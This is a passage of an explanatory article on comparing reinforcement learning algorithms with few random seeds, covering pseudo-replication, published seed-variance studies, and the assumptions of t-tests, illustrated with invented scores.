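# Comparing reinforcement learning algorithms with few random seeds: Mann-Whitney tests, t-tests and effect sizes

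## Seeds, runs and the comparison of two algorithms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a set of mathematics problems. At each step it observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. An episode is a stretch of interaction with a beginning and an end, such as one game, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Some definitions give less weight to later rewards. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) defines the return as $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1; $\gamma = 1$ gives the plain total. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning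 means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

Researchers who propose a new algorithm usually want to show that it earns higher returns than an older one. But the same algorithm, trained twice on the same task, can produce a good agent once and a poor one the next time, so the comparison requires statistics. Because training takes a lot of compute, most papers report only three to ten runs of each algorithm.

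*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies of rat, and an agent to a single rat. Watching one rat find its way through a maze is not enough to describe the subspecies, because that rat might be unusually quick or lazy. A run is one complete training of an algorithm, and it produces one agent. Researchers summarise each run by one score, usually an average of returns, but they differ on which returns to average. Patterson and colleagues average over all of learning because they care how much reward the agent earns along the way. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, average the returns of 100 evaluation episodes after training.

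### Where the randomness enters

A computer generates random-looking numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from one number, the random seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, and a new seed gives a new sequence and so a new, independent run. A reinforcement learning program usually uses these numbers to set the initial weights of its neural network, and it explores by trying some actions at random. The environment may add other chance events. Patterson and colleagues call the two main sources of variation nature and nurture. Agents start with different weights, and then differ further because each one sees a different stream of data. Early differences in that data can affect what comes later, because an agent generates its own training data. An agent that happens to reach the goal early collects different experience from then on.

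A seed controls different things in different experiments. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of small models that learn to locate items on a computer screen, the seed chooses 8,000 training prompts from a larger pool, sets their order and drives the sampling of the model's answers. All three runs start from the same pretrained weights, so the spread among them does not include any variation that a different starting model might bring.

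Hardware adds randomness that no seed controls. Graphics processors (GPUs) carry out many operations in parallel, and small differences in order and rounding can grow during training. Agarwal and colleagues note that fixing the seed may therefore fail to reproduce a run. In practice, "five seeds" in a paper means five runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers, recommends reporting the number of runs, the seeds and the hardware.

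### A score as a random draw

Agarwal and colleagues treat an algorithm's score on a task as a random variable. Each run gives one value from the distribution of scores that endless runs would produce, and that distribution has a true mean. An experimenter with five runs has a sample of five, and their average also depends on chance, since five other runs would have given a different average.

The example throughout uses the following invented data. Algorithms A and B each have five runs on the same task, and each run has one score.

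| Algorithm | Scores of the five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2900, 3000, 3100, 3200, 3300 | 3100 |
| B | 3400, 3500, 3600, 3700, 3800 | 3600 |

Algorithm B scores 500 points higher than A on average, and its worst run beats A's best. The statistical question is how likely ten runs would be to produce results like these by chance if the algorithms were equally good.

A significance test is a procedure for deciding whether to reject a null hypothesis, which is a statement of no difference whose exact form depends on the test. The hypothesis that two algorithms have the same mean score is weaker than the hypothesis that they have the same distribution of scores, because two distributions can share a mean and differ in spread. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

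A crude test is to pair each run of A with a run of B. B wins all five pairings, however the runs are paired. If the two algorithms have the same distribution of scores and ties never happen, each pairing is a fair coin toss, and B wins all five with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, or about 0.031. This is a one-sided p-value, because it counts only results that favour B. A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme result of five wins for A, and gives $2/32$, or about 0.063. A one-sided test is valid only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing any scores, because choosing the winning side afterwards halves the p-value without adding any evidence.

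The significance level is the p-value threshold below which a researcher rejects the null hypothesis. It is fixed in advance, by convention often at 0.05. The false positive rate is how often a test reports a difference when there is none, and it does not exceed the significance level if the test's assumptions hold. Power is how often a test detects a real difference of a given size. A two-sided coin-toss test with five pairs has no power at the 0.05 level, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.063 however far B is ahead of A. A sixth pair would lower the smallest p-value to $2/64$, about 0.031. The coin-toss test ignores the size of the gaps and uses only five of the 25 possible comparisons between a run of A and a run of B. The t-test and the Mann-Whitney U test use more of the information in the same ten numbers.

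The p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, although it is often misread that way. Another common mistake is to conclude from a large p-value that two algorithms are equal, when the test may only have had little power because there were few runs.

### The run as the unit of replication

The coin-toss argument works only if the five pairings are independent, and the same is true of every test that treats its data as separate draws. The unit of replication is whatever the experimenter independently repeated, which for a claim about an algorithm is the training run. A hundred evaluation episodes with one trained agent all use the same weights, so the luck that agent had in training affects all of them. They give a precise estimate of that agent's performance but almost no information about how other agents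 trained with the same algorithm would perform. Treating such repeats as independent data is a mistake that statisticians call pseudo-replication.

A little algebra shows the size of the damage. Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the agents' true quality from run to run, and let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of single episodes around the quality of their own agent. With $k$ runs and $m$ episodes per run, the variance of the overall average is

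$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{km}.$$

Running more episodes per run shrinks $\sigma_e^2/(km)$, the variance due to episodes, but doesn't change $\sigma_s^2/k$, the variance due to differences between runs. Counting all $km$ episodes as independent gives a total of $(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2)/(km)$. This is wrong because it divides $\sigma_s^2$ by $km$ rather than $k$.

Algorithm A's five scores have a variance of 25,000. This would be the variance if each score averaged 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_s = 150$ between seeds and $\sigma_e = 500$ between episodes, since $150^2 + 500^2/100 = 25{,}000$. The mean of the five runs then has a standard error (the standard deviation of an average) of about 71 points. Treating all 500 episodes as independent wrongly gives 23. With 1,000 episodes per run, the correct standard error falls only to 67, while the wrong one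 falls to 7.

Standard errors that are too small make p-values too small. If two algorithms have these spreads and the same true mean, the gap between their observed means has a standard deviation of 100 points, but the episode-counting calculation puts it at 33. With that estimate, any gap above 65 points counts as significant at the 0.05 level. Chance produces a gap that large in about half of such comparisons, so the test's false positive rate is about 50% instead of the nominal 5%.

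Real training runs can be worse than this invented case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rewards assigned by coin toss, to find out how much a model can improve without any feedback on correctness. The starting model answered 13.5% of 200 held-out arithmetic questions correctly. After training, eight runs that differed only in their seed scored between 2.5% and 77.5% on the same questions. The standard deviation across seeds is about 33 percentage points, while the uncertainty from having only 200 questions is about 3. A test that compared the best run with the worst, using questions as the unit of analysis, would give a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰ even though both runs used the same training procedure.

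Mao and colleagues write that "training seeds are the units of replication", so 200 evaluation questions do not amount to 200 independent training seeds. When the same seeds recur across many starting models, they average the results within each seed first and then compare the averages. They accept that this rule leaves wide intervals when there are few seeds. If none of eight runs reaches a target score, their 95% interval for the chance of reaching it runs from zero to 37%, and extra test questions would not narrow it.

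Repeated runs sometimes contain no variation at all. In *The Latent Bridge*, Li and Shi (2026) let a slow reasoning model advise a fast model that plays Atari games, and compared advice given as text with advice given as learned vectors. They played four episodes with each of three seeds and counted the result as a sample of 12. However, the fast model always took its highest-rated action, so all 12 episodes often came out the same. On Q\*bert, the text version scored 125 every time and the vector version 50 every time, and the test returned a p-value below 0.001. Twelve copies of one score hold no more information than one copy, but the test counts them as 12 observations. Li and Shi noticed this and called the p-value "mechanical, not a sampling statement". Their further experiments support this reading. When the model chose its actions partly at random, the gap vanished at one setting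 and reversed at another, to 250 for vectors against 88 for text. In their main comparison, which tunes the choice of actions separately for each method, Q\*bert is a tie.

On Ms. Pac-Man, where the episodes do vary, the vectors beat the text by 628 to 401, with a p-value of 0.01. The three seeds changed only the starting state of the game, not the training of the vector channel. If the episodes are independent, the p-value is therefore evidence that this one trained channel plays better than text from a range of starting positions. It doesn't show whether a second training of the channel would do as well, which is what matters to anyone who wants to adopt the method.

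Extra evaluation of each run helps only to a limited extent. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of agents in small grid worlds, separated variation between seeds from variation between evaluations of the same run. Evaluating every run three times cut the number of seeds needed to detect a gap of 5 percentage points only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation was between seeds. The units of replication also depend on the claim. For claims about maps beyond the 64 in the test set, maps are units of replication as well as seeds, and for one type of agent no number of seeds could have made up for having so few maps.

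*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) counts its observations properly. It compares two training methods on 14 benchmarks with three seeds each, which gives 42 differences between the methods, but its test averages over the benchmarks and uses only three observations, the seed-by-seed gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 percentage points. The resulting p-value of 0.012 applies to those 14 benchmarks. Planning an experiment requires the same care. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models by reinforcement learning, warns that a calculation of how many seeds to run is meaningless unless its standard deviation is the spread of one configuration's score across independent runs.

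### Why there are so few runs

If only runs count, the obvious remedy is to do more of them, but that takes a lot of compute. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs of a single algorithm on each of 50-odd Atari games, under the standard protocol, take more than 1,000 days of GPU time, or about four days per run. They found that five runs or fewer had been common since DQN, the agent that brought deep learning to Atari games, and that 3 to 10 runs had become the norm. Benchmarks that need less compute did not change this much. Atari 100k allows an agent only two to three hours of play per game, yet most published results on it still used three or five runs.

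Papers from 2026 show the same range, with language models at the lower end. *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning designed for speed, reports ten seeds. *CIG*, on exploration, uses five in all its experiments. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* uses two and cites them as support for the stability of its findings. *What Broke & Why* calculates that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about a hundred seeds, and remarks that almost nobody runs that many.

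*CriPO* (2026), which trains language models against written grading criteria, reports one run per configuration in its main tables because a complete run takes so long. It also repeats a small part of the work with three seeds, comparing CriPO with the standard method, GRPO, for one model in two subject areas. In both areas, every CriPO run finished above the corresponding GRPO runs. The invented data show the same pattern, but with five runs per algorithm instead of three.

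## How much results change with the random seed alone

Comparing an algorithm with itself shows how much of a gap between two algorithms could be luck. If researchers train one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five, any difference between the groups comes from chance. Three teams made such comparisons between 2017 and 2021, and later work on the statistics of reinforcement learning builds on their papers.

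### Ten runs of TRPO, split in two

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tested two algorithms on two simulated robots. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits how far each update can change the policy. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns from stored past experience and explores by adding noise to its actions. The robots were HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with stable dynamics, and Hopper, a single leg that falls over easily. After tuning the settings, they trained each algorithm ten times with different seeds, split the runs at random into two groups of five, and plotted each group's average learning curve. For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the curves lay far apart, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. On Hopper, the same procedure gave t = 2.22 and p = 0.18.

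Islam and colleagues were concerned about researchers picking favorable seeds, because several code libraries, including the one they used, contained routines that searched for the best random seed. A researcher who used such a routine for a new algorithm, or who happened to get bad seeds for the baseline, could report an improvement that came entirely from the seeds. Henderson's 2017 master's thesis, *Reproducibility and Reusability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cites 2012 advice from the deep learning literature to tune the seed like any other setting. Henderson objects that in reinforcement learning the seed can also change the conditions the agent meets, so tuning it resembles changing the data set between two methods.

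The experiment became widely known through *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), which examined network sizes, reward scaling and code libraries as well as seeds, using four algorithms (TRPO, DDPG, PPO and ACKTR). Its figure for the split experiment plots average return on HalfCheetah over two million training steps, with two curves, both labelled "Random Average (5 runs)". The t and p in the caption are identical to those in the workshop paper, so the two papers almost certainly report the same test and should not count as two pieces of evidence.

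The shading in the figure marks one standard error on either side of the mean. When two such bands just touch, t is about 1.4 and, with five runs per group, the p-value is about 0.2. Curves can therefore look separate even when the evidence for a difference is weak.

The printed p-value also doesn't match the printed t statistic. A t-test's p-value depends on the t statistic, which is the difference between two means divided by the estimated standard error of that difference, and on the degrees of freedom. An ordinary t-test on ten runs and two means has 10 − 2 = 8 degrees of freedom, so t = −9.09 gives a p-value near 0.00002, roughly a hundred times smaller than the printed one. Even with 4 degrees of freedom, the fewest that any common version of the test uses for two groups of five, the p-value would be about 0.0008, still below the printed value.

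The caption describes an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution". Most likely the researchers ran a test at every point of the learning curve, then averaged the t values and the p-values separately. Other results in the workshop paper fit this reading. A comparison of network sizes has the same p-value of 0.0016 with t = −11.34. A comparison on Hopper has t = −0.13 and p = 0.23, although a single test with t so close to zero would give a p-value of about 0.9. Averaging can produce this mismatch because positive and negative t values cancel, while p-values are never negative.

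An average of t statistics over a learning curve has no standard interpretation. The t statistic becomes very large wherever the runs within each group happen to lie close together, so a few points on the curve can dominate the mean. Neighbouring points are also strongly correlated, because a run that is ahead after one million steps is usually still ahead a little later. Testing the whole curve therefore adds much less evidence than testing the same number of independent points would.

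Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. Whatever statistic is used to compare the groups, a random division has a probability of at least 1/126, or about 0.008, of being the most lopsided one. A p-value of 0.0016 is below this minimum, so it overstates how rare the split is. Neither paper reports results for the other 125 divisions.

The experiment shows that two groups of five runs, using the same code and settings, can have average learning curves that look like they come from different algorithms. It does not show how often this happens, because it used only one split of one set of runs.

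Henderson and colleagues list the number of runs in seven well-known papers. Three papers used five runs, one used three, and one used between three and nine. The other two averaged only their best runs: the top five in one, and the top two or three in the other. A blog post by the Flowers research team at the French institute INRIA describes all the papers as using fewer than five seeds, which the list contradicts. Selecting the best runs does more harm than having few runs, because it biases the average upward. In the invented data, algorithm A averages 3100 over its five runs but 3250 over its best two, an increase of 150 points, or almost one standard deviation, with no change to the algorithm.

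Variation across seeds differed greatly between algorithms and tasks. On HalfCheetah, DDPG had a mean return of 5037 over five runs, with a 95% interval from 3664 to 6574, while TRPO had a mean of 1255 and an interval from 999 to 1464. On Hopper, DDPG had a mean of 1632 and an interval from 607 to 2370, while TRPO's interval was only 2854 to 3076. The number of seeds that is enough for one algorithm may therefore be far too small for another in the same comparison.

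Results also depend on the implementation. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and obtained average returns of 1939, 834 and 205. Running more seeds does not fix a comparison with a poorly implemented baseline, because it only makes the estimate of that implementation's return more precise.

### DDPG against itself

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran a cleaner comparison of an algorithm with itself, presenting it as two unnamed algorithms with five runs each on HalfCheetah. They scored each run by its average return over the last 100 evaluation episodes. This gives one number per run and one test, which avoids the problem of averaging over a learning curve. Algorithm 1 appeared to win, and two methods found the difference significant at the 0.05 level. Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal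 variance in the two groups, gave p = 0.031. A bootstrap interval, obtained by resampling the runs, put the difference between 259 and 1564 points.

Colas and colleagues then revealed that the two algorithms were the same DDPG code from the same library, so the true difference was zero, a value outside the interval.

The tests probably found a significant gap here because the five runs in each group happened to resemble each other, which made the estimated standard error too small. The width of the interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 600 points among the runs of each group. Elsewhere in the tutorial, five runs of DDPG on the same task have a standard deviation of 1341, and ten runs have one of 1086. If the true figure is near 1100, the difference between the means of two groups of five has a standard deviation of about 700 points, and chance alone will produce a gap of at least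 900, the middle of the interval, in about one comparison out of five.

With a threshold of 0.05, we expect about one such false alarm in every twenty comparisons of identical algorithms, so this example alone does not show that anything is wrong with the test. Colas and colleagues therefore also split 42 runs of DDPG at random many times, and found that both methods raised false alarms more than 5% of the time when the groups were small.

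The example shows that a small sample can't be defended, as it often is, by reporting statistics alongside it. A paper that reports five seeds, a p-value and an interval that excludes zero follows better practice than most of the papers that Henderson and colleagues listed, but the same results can occur when the two algorithms being compared are identical.

### A hundred runs of each algorithm on Atari

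Two groups of five runs show that chance can mislead, but measuring the full range of results takes many more runs. Agarwal and colleagues did this for the 26 games of Atari 100k by training five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each game. They also trained a variant of DrQ 100 times per game and ran DER another 100 times per game, for a total of 18,200 training runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

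Papers on this benchmark usually report one number per algorithm, the median score. Researchers rescale each game's scores so that a random player has 0 and an average human has 1, average them over the runs, and take the median of the 26 game averages. To see how much this median depends on luck, Agarwal and colleagues drew a small set of runs from their hundred, computed the median, and repeated this 100,000 times. This gave the range of medians that a paper with that many runs could have reported. For each algorithm, they drew as many runs as its original publication had used, which was five for DER, OTR and DrQ, ten for SPR and twenty for CURL.

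The ranges were wide, and several published medians lay far above or below the expected value. OTR scored higher than DER in the published results, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be better. With five runs, the 95% interval for SPR's improvement over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 is human performance, so an experiment of that size could not have settled which was better.

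Seeds account for only part of the gap between a published median and the expected one. DER and OTR had no public code for this benchmark, so Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own versions, and they changed one setting of DER. CURL's creators also used an unusual protocol, reporting the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far above the published figure for CURL. Only the width of the resampled ranges measures chance alone, because the runs behind each range share the same code and settings.

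The median is also biased when there are few runs, because noise in the game averages changes which games fall in the middle of the ranking, and the resulting errors do not cancel. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over the variant of DrQ. Subtracting one algorithm's median from another's does not remove the bias, because its size and direction depend on the algorithm.

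The medians did not settle until 50 to 100 runs, although many researchers regarded 20 or 30 as plenty. Agarwal and colleagues checked this with another self-comparison. They took two sets of SPR runs and raised all the scores in one set by a fixed percentage, so that they knew the size of the true improvement. Detecting a 25% improvement with medians took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. With no improvement, the medians of two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%. These figures apply to the median on this benchmark; the summary score that Agarwal and colleagues recommend instead needs fewer runs.

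They also checked how much randomness the hardware adds by training DER twice with the same 100 seeds. The correlation between the two sets of scores was small, so the seed did not determine a run's score.

Benchmarks have become faster since then, which makes larger samples practical. *CRAX* used ten seeds because it found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly afterwards. Any confidence interval for a mean narrows in roughly this way, however noisy the algorithm is. With the usual formula, the half-width of a 95% interval is about 2.5 standard deviations at three runs, 1.2 at five and 0.7 at ten. The flattening after five seeds therefore comes from the formula and doesn't show whether the remaining width is small enough to separate two algorithms.

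### Seeds in the training of language models

The agents in these critiques began with random weights. A language model already has most of its abilities when reinforcement learning starts, and all runs usually begin from the same weights. Several papers from 2026 include small seed studies, typically with three runs, in which average accuracy varies much less.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a new method called VEPO on six mathematics benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached an average accuracy of 58.9%, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.44 points. This standard deviation is less than 1% of the mean, compared with 29% for the ten DDPG runs of Colas and colleagues. VEPO beat GRPO by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points with the three seeds, several times the variation between runs. In *WinDOM*, the best model's accuracy on three test sets varied by only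 0.4 to 0.9 points between seeds.

The improvements that papers claim have also become smaller, so they need to be compared with the variation between seeds. *QLPO* (2026) trains models to give shorter answers. Its accuracy was 69.0%, against 68.7% for GRPO. This difference of 0.3 points is smaller than the standard deviations across three seeds, which were 0.4 and 0.5, so the experiment cannot distinguish the methods on accuracy. Answers became 27% shorter, from about 9,300 to 6,800 tokens (the word pieces a model writes). The length of GRPO's answers had a standard deviation of about 1,100 tokens, or 12%, so runs with similar accuracy can still differ noticeably in how the models behave.

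Averaging over benchmarks also hides some of the variation. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three runs each of two methods, GRPO and VC-PPO. GRPO's averages over six benchmarks were 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5, but its scores on one of them, the AIME24 competition problems, were 26.5, 24.2 and 24.6. GRPO led VC-PPO on AIME24 by 0.6 points in the first run of each method, but VC-PPO led by 1.1 when all three runs were averaged. If the three-run averages are right, a paper that reported only the first runs would have named the wrong leader on AIME24.

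The clearest reversal comes from *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), which compares GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on AIME problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that each trained model solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

| Seed | GRPO, 1 attempt | Cue-GRPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, 256 attempts | Cue-GRPO, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
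| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

With one attempt, Cue-GRPO scores higher than GRPO with seed 42 and lower with the other two seeds. The paper's main experiment uses seed 42, where Cue-GRPO leads by 1.0 point, but its average lead over the three seeds is 0.1. With 256 attempts, Cue-GRPO scores higher with every seed, which is better evidence. However, GRPO's score varies by 4.5 points across seeds, more than Cue-GRPO's largest gain, and the GRPO run with seed 42 beats two of the three Cue-GRPO runs. Comparing the methods seed by seed removes this variation only if runs with the same seed share something that affects the score, such as the order of the training problems.

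Runs that start from the same weights can still diverge. The models that Mao and colleagues trained on coin-toss rewards began as identical copies but ended far apart. A plausible explanation is that informative rewards pull every run towards similar behaviour, while random rewards let runs drift apart.

Three runs are also too few to show that a method is stable. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation, given three runs, extends from about half the observed value to about six times it. The observed standard deviation of 0.44 points for GRPO in *The Illusion of Diversity* is therefore compatible with a true value between 0.2 and 2.8 points. At the upper end, a gain of two points would be within the ordinary difference between two runs of the same method.

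## The t-test and the assumptions that returns break

A t-test uses the size of the gaps, which the coin-toss test ignores. Its statistic, t, is the gap between the two average scores divided by the estimated standard error of that gap. The null hypothesis is that the two algorithms have the same mean score. William Sealy Gosset, writing as "Student", published the method in 1908 for use with small samples, so having only five runs does not rule it out. But the p-value depends on assumptions about the scores, and returns violate several of them.

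### From the gap to a p-value

Write $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ for the two average scores, $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the numbers of runs, and $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ for the sample variances (the sum of squared deviations from the average, divided by one less than the number of runs). Student's t-test assumes that both algorithms vary equally, so it pools the two variances into one estimate:

$$s_p^2 = \frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2 + (n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}, \qquad t = \frac{\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A}{s_p\sqrt{1/n_A+1/n_B}}.$$

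In the invented data, both variances are 25,000, so the pooled variance is also 25,000. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{25{,}000 \times 2/5} = 100$ points. The gap is 500 points, so t = 5.0.

How unusual that is depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimate of the spread. Algorithm A's scores deviate from their average by −200, −100, 0, 100 and 200. Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so any four determine the fifth. Each algorithm therefore contributes four degrees of freedom, for a total of eight.

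If the scores follow normal distributions with equal means and equal variances, then t follows Student's t-distribution with eight degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The probability of a value at least as far from zero as 5.0 is then about 0.001. The two-sided coin-toss test gave 0.063 for the same ten numbers. The t-test's p-value is smaller partly because the test uses the size of the gaps and partly because it assumes a bell shape, which assigns probabilities to events far too rare to expect in ten runs.

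Welch's t-test drops the assumption of equal variances. It keeps the two variances apart, and it estimates the degrees of freedom $\nu$ from the data:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B}}, \qquad \nu \approx \frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1}+\dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}.$$

For the invented data, Welch's test again gives t = 5.0 and eight degrees of freedom. When both algorithms have $n$ runs, the two tests produce the same t and can differ only in their degrees of freedom, which lie between $n-1$ and $2n-2$ for Welch's test.

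The 2018 tutorial by Colas and colleagues compares five runs of standard DDPG on HalfCheetah with five runs of a variant that adds noise to its network's weights instead of its actions. Standard DDPG had a mean of 3523 and a standard deviation of 1341, while the variant had a mean of 4905 and a standard deviation of 990. The standard error of the difference is 745 points, which gives a t of 1.85. With 7.4 Welch degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.10, so the variant's 39% lead is not significant.

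### What two or three runs can say about spread

The critical value is the t that a result must reach to be significant. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* gives these values for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. The last column converts them into the smallest significant gap, in pooled standard deviations.

| Runs per algorithm | Degrees of freedom | Critical t | Smallest significant gap |
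|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.303 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.776 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.306 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 18 | 2.101 | 0.9 |

Algorithm B's lead is 3.2 pooled standard deviations. With the same gap and spread, the p-value would be 0.018 with only three runs each and 0.087 with two.

The critical value rises because the denominator of t is an estimate. If researchers knew the true spread, t would follow the normal curve and the threshold would be 1.96 for any number of runs. With two runs per algorithm, the runs sometimes land close together by luck, which makes the estimated spread tiny and t very large even though the averages hardly differ. The heavy tails of Student's distribution allow for this. A researcher who used 1.96 instead would have a false positive rate of 9% with five runs per algorithm, 12% with three and 19% with two.

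The standard deviation of two runs is the absolute difference between them divided by $\sqrt{2}$. A's runs of 2900 and 3000 give an estimate of 71 points, its runs of 2900 and 3300 give 283, and all five runs give 158. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.45 to 32 times the value estimated from two runs, and from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value estimated from five.

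Small samples also tend to underestimate the standard deviation. When Colas and colleagues simulated normally distributed scores, the standard deviation of five draws was about 6% too small on average, and individual estimates were often much further off. The estimates were also unstable in their comparison of two versions of DDPG, where the standard version had the larger standard deviation with five runs but the smaller one with ten (1086 against 1454).

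### Independent runs

Independence is the assumption that returns meet most easily, because runs with different seeds normally don't affect one another. Counting episodes as separate runs violates it and causes the large errors described earlier. Independence can also fail, less obviously, when both algorithms use the same seeds.

A shared seed can make a run of A and a run of B good or bad together. If their scores have correlation $r$ and each algorithm's scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference within a pair has variance $2\sigma^2(1-r)$. An ordinary t-test assumes $r = 0$, so it rejects the null hypothesis too rarely when the correlation is positive and too often when it is negative. The paired t-test avoids this by using only the $n$ differences. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) takes the same approach with intervals.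 It starts run $i$ of every variant from the same random number generator state and compares variants using the 50 differences.

Patterson and colleagues recommend pairing, but point out that agents given the same seed may have very little randomness in common. Initializing two networks of different sizes uses different numbers of random values, which leaves the generator in a different state for each agent, so the agents start in different places. They therefore suggest separate generators for the agent and the environment, so that paired agents at least get the same starting positions. Graphics processors can weaken the link further, as they did when Agarwal and colleagues reused the same seeds for DER.

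Pairing also lowers the degrees of freedom, from eight to four with five pairs, which raises the critical value from 2.306 to 2.776. By the variance formula, the correlation has to exceed about 0.3 to make up for that. With three pairs it has to exceed about 0.6.

In a paired t-test, the pairs must come from the design of the experiment. The invented scores are listed in ascending order, and pairing them by position gives five differences of exactly 500 points, with zero spread and an infinite t-statistic. That result is only an artifact of the sorting.

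### Normal scores

The t-statistic follows Student's distribution exactly only when the scores are normal. The average of normal scores is normal for any number of runs, and it is independent of their sample variance. Neither is true for a skewed distribution. A run from the long tail shifts the average and inflates the variance at the same time.

Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to see how their scores were distributed. The task was Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and the agent loses one point per step. The average final return was about −425, but few agents scored near it. Most finished near −450, and a smaller group finished near −250.

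Other algorithms produce score distributions with similar shapes. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) trained PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), two standard algorithms, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. It applied the Shapiro-Wilk test, whose null hypothesis is that data come from a normal distribution. Only about 32% of the score distributions passed, and the rest were skewed or had two peaks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored around zero, more than one standard deviation from the mean.

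Some departures from normality come from rare failures. Patterson and colleagues saw DQN occasionally collapse in nearly every environment they tried. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off into space and collected enormous penalties until the episode hit its time limit. In Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff at once. Such runs give the distribution a long lower tail. PuddleWorld, discussed in a later section, shows how easily ten runs can miss it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports interquartile means because its returns had heavy tails or two peaks in several settings. With nine seeds, it drops the two best and two worst runs and averages the other five.

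A researcher with five runs cannot reliably tell whether this problem is present. Suppose, as a simplification of the Mountain Car result, that every agent scores exactly −450 or −250. An average of −425 then means that one agent in eight scores −250. The chance that five runs include no such agent is $(7/8)^5$, or 51%, and in those cases no test or plot of the data could reveal the second peak. Three PPO runs on the pendulum task would include no failure about a third of the time.

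Normality tests have little power in small samples, where departures from normality distort the t-test most, so passing one with five runs is almost no evidence that returns are normally distributed. Using such a test to choose between a t-test and an alternative is also bad practice, because the choice then depends on the same few noisy numbers as the comparison. A researcher can instead look at earlier studies of the same algorithm and task with many more runs.

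Five runs can be too few to justify the t-test by the central limit theorem, as is usually done. Under the theorem, the average of independent draws approaches a normal distribution as the number of draws grows, whatever the distribution of the single draws. In the simplified Mountain Car case, the average of five runs is −450 in 51% of experiments, −410 in 37% and −370 in 10%. These separate spikes, with the tallest at the lower end, look nothing like a bell curve. The theorem also covers only the average, while t divides by an estimated spread, which is poorly estimated from five runs for the reasons already given.

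### One extraordinary run

Suppose B's best run had scored 13,800 instead of 3800 and nothing else had changed. B's average would rise from 3600 to 5600, so its lead over A would grow from 500 points to 2500. The table shows how the test result changes, with a milder case in between.

| B's best run | Gap between averages | Standard error | t | p (Student) | p (Welch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3800 | 500 | 100 | 5.0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
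| 4800 | 700 | 265 | 2.6 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 13,800 | 2500 | 2052 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

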